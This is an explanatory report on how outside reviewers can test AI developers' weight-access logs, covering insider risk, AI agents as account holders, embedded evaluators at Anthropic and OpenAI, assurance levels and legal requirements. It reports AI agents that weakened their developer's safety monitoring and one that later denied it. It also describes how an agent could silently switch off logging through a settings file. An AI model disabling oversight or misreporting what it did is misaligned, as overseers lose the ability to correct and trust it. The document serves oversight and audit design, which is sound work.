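Chips might one day supply another record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save, and ideally sign, a snapshot or hash of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. Signed snapshots could reveal that a model was running on machines missing from the developer's list. They would not show that somebody had copied the files to a drive and never run them, and a thief who ran the model would presumably use chips that send no records to the developer.

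None of these records fully replaces a customer's books, and the developer keeps most of them, so the reviewer has to test them too.

#### A single copy can be the whole loss

Accounting errors vary in size, and a company can correct them by publishing new figures. With model weights, the first complete copy may cause nearly all the damage, and the developer can't undo it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the RAND study's lead author explains that running a stolen model costs very little compared with producing one.

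Theft of a model's weights rules out the usual allowance for small errors, and it also makes late detection a problem. Financial auditors often find errors months later, when the company can still correct the accounts. A reviewer who discovers a theft in April can warn the developer and the authorities, but the thief may have had the model since January.

#### The people who run the log

Companies usually try not to let the person who handles the cash also keep the books. An AI developer may find it harder to separate these roles, because the engineers who know the weight storage systems best may also be the ones who set up their logging.

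Some security plans leave out insiders. RAND's second security level does not address them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly the third level, which does cover insiders. The lab described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) limits how much data can leave employees' devices and requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets, but its defences are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders.

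The log is weak evidence about anyone who could both copy the weights and change the record of the copying. RAND's one-way link reduces the number of such people, because even the engineers who run the storage servers cannot edit records the servers have already sent.

A shorter list of people with access would also make the reviewer's work easier. The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about this, with some insisting that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens and others thinking such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND's third level allows 50 people to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, but only 20 to copy them. The forty staff in the invented case would be within the first limit, but if all of them could make copies, they would be double the second.

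### Programs and AI agents as account holders

Service accounts made 29,307 of the 41,940 reads in the invented quarter, or 70%. For those reads the log records a program, so the reviewer has to find the person responsible by tracing the read to a job, the job to the account that submitted it, and that account to a person. Each step relies on a different record. If 5% of the entries have no match at each of the three steps, and the gaps are unrelated, about 14% of these reads, or roughly 4,200, cannot be traced to anyone.

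The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check that companies document and monitor the service accounts in their automated model systems, and that records link model changes to individuals. These checks work well when a person starts each job, but less well when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software itself, starts one on its own partway through a task.

A reviewer should treat every AI agent as an account holder. Each agent needs its own account, and the log should record which model it runs on, what task it was doing and who assigned the task. If an agent works through an engineer's login, everything it does appears in the log under the engineer's name. The forty names in the developer's log could then represent forty people and several hundred agents, and the claim that only forty staff opened the files would be wrong even though the names were correct.

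Existing guidance barely covers this. The Cloud Security Alliance has a control for restricting agents to the tools they need, but the audit steps listed under it for model developers deal with users' consent and identities in training data. An auditor who followed those steps exactly would not test what the agents could access.

Agents' access can also change during the period under review. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a lab where coding agents can use some internal systems and the deployed model's access to internal resources can expand over time. A list of permissions from 31 March might therefore be wrong for January. The lab is also subject to SB 53, a California law that requires it to assess the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that they get around oversight. If a developer has made such an assessment,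 the reviewer can ask for it and compare the access it describes with the live settings.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). That monitoring may not have been a log of access to weights, but the incident shows that a reviewer cannot identify a log's administrators from job titles. An administrator is any person, program or agent that can change what the log records, whether or not anyone meant to give it that power.

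The reviewer should therefore build the list of administrators from the permissions each account actually has, including indirect ones. For example, an agent with no account on the logging system could still turn off the recording of reads if it can edit a settings file that another program applies to the storage servers every night. The reviewer can test for this by having an engineer make a harmless change to the file through an account with the same permissions, then checking whether the change reaches the servers without anyone's approval.

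Asking an agent what it did is a form of inquiry, and the agent's answer needs at least as much checking as an engineer's. The reviewer should compare the answer with a record that the agent could not edit.

Separation of duties also needs rethinking. A developer might have one agent propose changes to the logging settings and another approve them. This involves two accounts, but if both agents run on the same model, whatever led the first to weaken the log could easily lead the second to accept the change. The model might even be the one whose weights the log protects. The reviewer should look for evidence that changes to this log were approved by a person who was able to refuse them, and that this person has sometimes refused.

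## What outside reviewers at AI companies can check and report today

In late 2026 outside reviewers began working inside two AI developers. The assessments they have described cover how models behave and how fast AI research is moving, but not who opened the model weights. Their agreements with the developers still show how much access a developer will grant and what it will let a reviewer publish.

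### The reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). They have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

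Two other Anthropic evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as testing and attacking models, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and testing safeguards. SecureBio is known for a test of models' virology knowledge. None of this work involves checking who can copy the weights.

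OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while OpenAI trains its models and uses them internally. Depending on the assessment, reviewers may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints.

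| Reviewer | What the reviewer examines | Records most like an access log |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, including how far AI speeds up research | Whatever the internal tools show |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | None named |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Records of behaviour that monitors flagged |
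| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Transcripts of earlier training and test runs |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | None named |

### Whether they could test a weight-access log

Employee-like access may not be enough to test the access log. At a well-run developer, most employees cannot open the weight store's logging settings or query its records. A reviewer of the log needs access closer to an auditor's, with permission to view the live settings and their history but not change them, and to sit with the engineer who runs the query. METR's six staff at Anthropic could ask for both, but they might not get them.

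Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents. It doesn't list security logs. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Transluce can make further requests during its review, which OpenAI can approve or decline. Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. A reviewer of weight access would benefit from the same term, because readers would at least learn if the developer refused to run the query with the reviewer watching.

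#### Talking to engineers

The easiest way to show that a list of weight copies is wrong is to talk to the people who make the copies. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors at OpenAI seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

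These limits would be serious for a weight review. In the invented case, the researcher who copied the weights to a spare server in February would probably not be on the list of approved interviewees. The only record of the copy might be a message telling a colleague where it was. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

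#### Monitoring records as a population

Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. This is similar to showing that no copy of the weights left the building, because in both cases the reviewer is trying to show that something did not happen. OpenAI will give Apollo Research records of flagged behaviour, at least for the first stage of its work, but a test that starts from those records cannot find attempts the monitors missed.

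METR's work at OpenAI comes closer to a completeness test. METR will have both the monitoring records and transcripts of what the model did in training, and its task includes finding failures that the monitors missed. It can therefore start with a transcript and check for a matching alert. But OpenAI also produces the transcripts, so METR would still need evidence that none are missing.

Reviewers' other work could also help test a weight-access log. METR plans to sample answers from checkpoints, and a server has to load a checkpoint's weights before it can answer. If METR records which checkpoints it used and when, a later reviewer could check whether the log shows those loads. METR's records would be independent of the developer, but they would cover only one approved way of accessing the weights, and a server that had already loaded the weights might not read them from storage again.

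### What a reviewer may publish

A year earlier, OpenAI kept much tighter control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit publications for written approval, and the contract terms were themselves confidential. A tester who thought something important had been left out because of the terms would presumably have needed permission to tell readers.

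The new agreements let reviewers report more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect the conclusions.

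Apollo Research also cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may say so. Auditors don't rely on conversations alone either, but they can report what a person said and note that nobody has confirmed it, which is sometimes useful.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The same restriction would be a particular problem in a review of model weights, because the reviewer could publish a clean result for last year's model but nothing about an unreleased one.

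#### Stating that evidence is untested

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what a reviewer can disclose under two sets of terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an older agreement. They disclose in its opening lines that the agreement let Anthropic veto publication, that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that their only evidence was Anthropic's internal Risk Report.

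Readers can therefore tell that the three reviewers assessed the reasoning in a company document but did not check the records behind it. A reviewer who receives only a log extract could disclose that in a few sentences, as these reviewers did.

METR worked under the second set of terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The report assesses the speed of AI research, so it provides no evidence about weights. METR had much deeper access and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

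METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much of the argument is missing. They can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

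METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but said it was plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A similar table would suit a report on a weight-access log. It might disclose that the reviewer read the query and the settings history but is not allowed to describe either, and that the list of storage locations is confidential. It should also distinguish evidence that the reviewer tested but the developer redacted from evidence that the reviewer never tested. Untested evidence is far weaker, but the two could look much the same in a short public report.

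#### Who sees the rest

Redaction makes the job harder for other people who have a duty to check the company. Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report (Byrne 2026). Anthropic declined because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. On 4 December Byrne then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Security would give the developer a better reason than competition to keep findings about a weight log secret, because a report that names a storage server with no logging could show a thief which server to target. Some delay before publication is therefore sensible. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings first. The reviewer and the developer should agree in advance when the delay will end.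 It would also help to agree on a body outside the developer to receive the full report, since a committee of the developer's own parent would only partly meet that need.

### How much each assurance level takes on trust

These arrangements vary so much that the word "independent" conveys little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show the differences.

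- **Level 1.** Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. They take much of the company's information on trust.
- **Level 2.** They see more internal information, speak to staff and look at the organisation as well as its systems. They depend less on the company's statements but still work largely from records it supplies.
- **Level 3.** Access is deeper and continues over time, so auditors can check important records for themselves instead of accepting a selection.
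- **Level 4.** Auditors allow for a company that is actively trying to deceive them, and take as little as possible on trust.

Fraud is more likely to go undetected at the first two levels because the company has more influence over what the auditors see and when. A dishonest developer could prepare a clean extract for a few weeks' visit, or leave one storage location off the list. It would find it much harder to keep a false log consistent for years while auditors checked it against other records.

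Logs with cryptographic provenance belong to the upper levels. Each record carries proof of which system produced it and that nobody has changed it since, so auditors don't have to take an engineer's word for either. As with a hash chain, auditors would still need another way to find events that the system never recorded.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues seems to be at or below the first level, since they saw only one report. METR's November assessment is probably closer to the second. For weights, a reviewer who receives a file by email is at the first level at best, however large the file is.

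### What the law requires

No law in California or the European Union, the two places with the most relevant rules in force, requires a developer to have an outsider test its weight-access log. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, and how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law forbids materially false statements about whether a developer is following its framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require an independent audit of the framework.

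An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't name an auditor. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific. Its security measures include outside security reviews and an internal registry of the locations of unreleased weights. This registry is close to the list of copies that a weight reviewer needs to test first. A security review doesn't have to include that test, and reviewers often look for ways to break in rather than check whether a record is complete.

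Anthropic says that it and the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's four agreements may satisfy the accord, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. A developer could keep either promise without showing anyone a log of access to its weights.

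Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator for the most advanced AI, though none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and one, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator with legal powers would not need to negotiate access as Transluce does, but would still have to ask for the settings history and the list of copies, and know how to use them.

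### Wording the finding

GAO's three outcomes describe data more usefully than "secure" or "verified". A reviewer finds the data sufficiently reliable, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability, always for a stated purpose. The same log can receive all three findings when a reviewer uses it to answer different questions.

Take the corrected log of 41,940 reads, and suppose the developer refused to hand over its network records. The reviewer could write:

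**Sufficiently reliable:** *The log is sufficiently reliable for identifying which accounts read the central store's weights from 1 January to 31 March.*

**Not sufficiently reliable:** *The log is not sufficiently reliable for counting the people who read the weights, because nine engineers shared an account that made 2,160 of the reads.*

**Undetermined:** *The log's reliability for showing that no copy left the data centres is undetermined, because the developer withheld the network records needed to test it.*

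The second outcome requires a known fault that matters for the question. The third, "undetermined", means that the reviewer could not find out whether there is such a fault. "Undetermined" is wrong if the reviewer has found one, though developers may prefer it because it sounds milder, and reviewers may be tempted to use it to avoid an argument.

"The reviewer found no evidence of theft" is worse than any of these sentences because it could be true whether the reviewer tested every record for a year or spent an afternoon looking at a spreadsheet.

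#### Scope limits

A report should state the limits of a review next to the conclusion they affect. If they are in an appendix, people will soon repeat the conclusion without them. For a review of a weight-access log, the reader needs to know which models, storage locations and dates it covered, who queried the log, which outside records the reviewer used, and what the developer refused to provide or redacted.

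The report should distinguish limitations that narrow its conclusions from those that invalidate them, because an unordered list can hide the most important one. If the reviewer could not examine backups, the log may still be good evidence about the central store. But if the reviewer could not find out who was able to delete records, it is hard to say anything firm about missing reads anywhere.

#### Management's written statements

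Auditors also ask managers to sign a letter confirming certain facts, which they call written representations. For a weight-access log, a senior executive could confirm that the developer has:

- named every place where it knows the weights existed during the period;
- disclosed every logging failure and every known or suspected case of unauthorised access;
- given the reviewer all the records requested, or listed the ones it withheld;
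- told the reviewer about anyone, including any AI agent, who could alter the log.

The PCAOB treats such letters as evidence but not as a substitute for testing. An executive can sign in good faith without knowing about the spare server. The letter is most useful for facts that leave little trace, such as a suspicion that the security team discussed but never wrote down. It also makes lying riskier, because a named person has signed it.

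If managers refuse to sign a written statement, a financial auditor cannot give an opinion free of reservations. A reviewer of model weight access should be at least as strict and report the refusal. If managers do sign, the report should attribute the statement to them, as in "The developer's head of security stated that no other copies existed." Writing only "No other copies existed" would present the executive's belief as the reviewer's finding.
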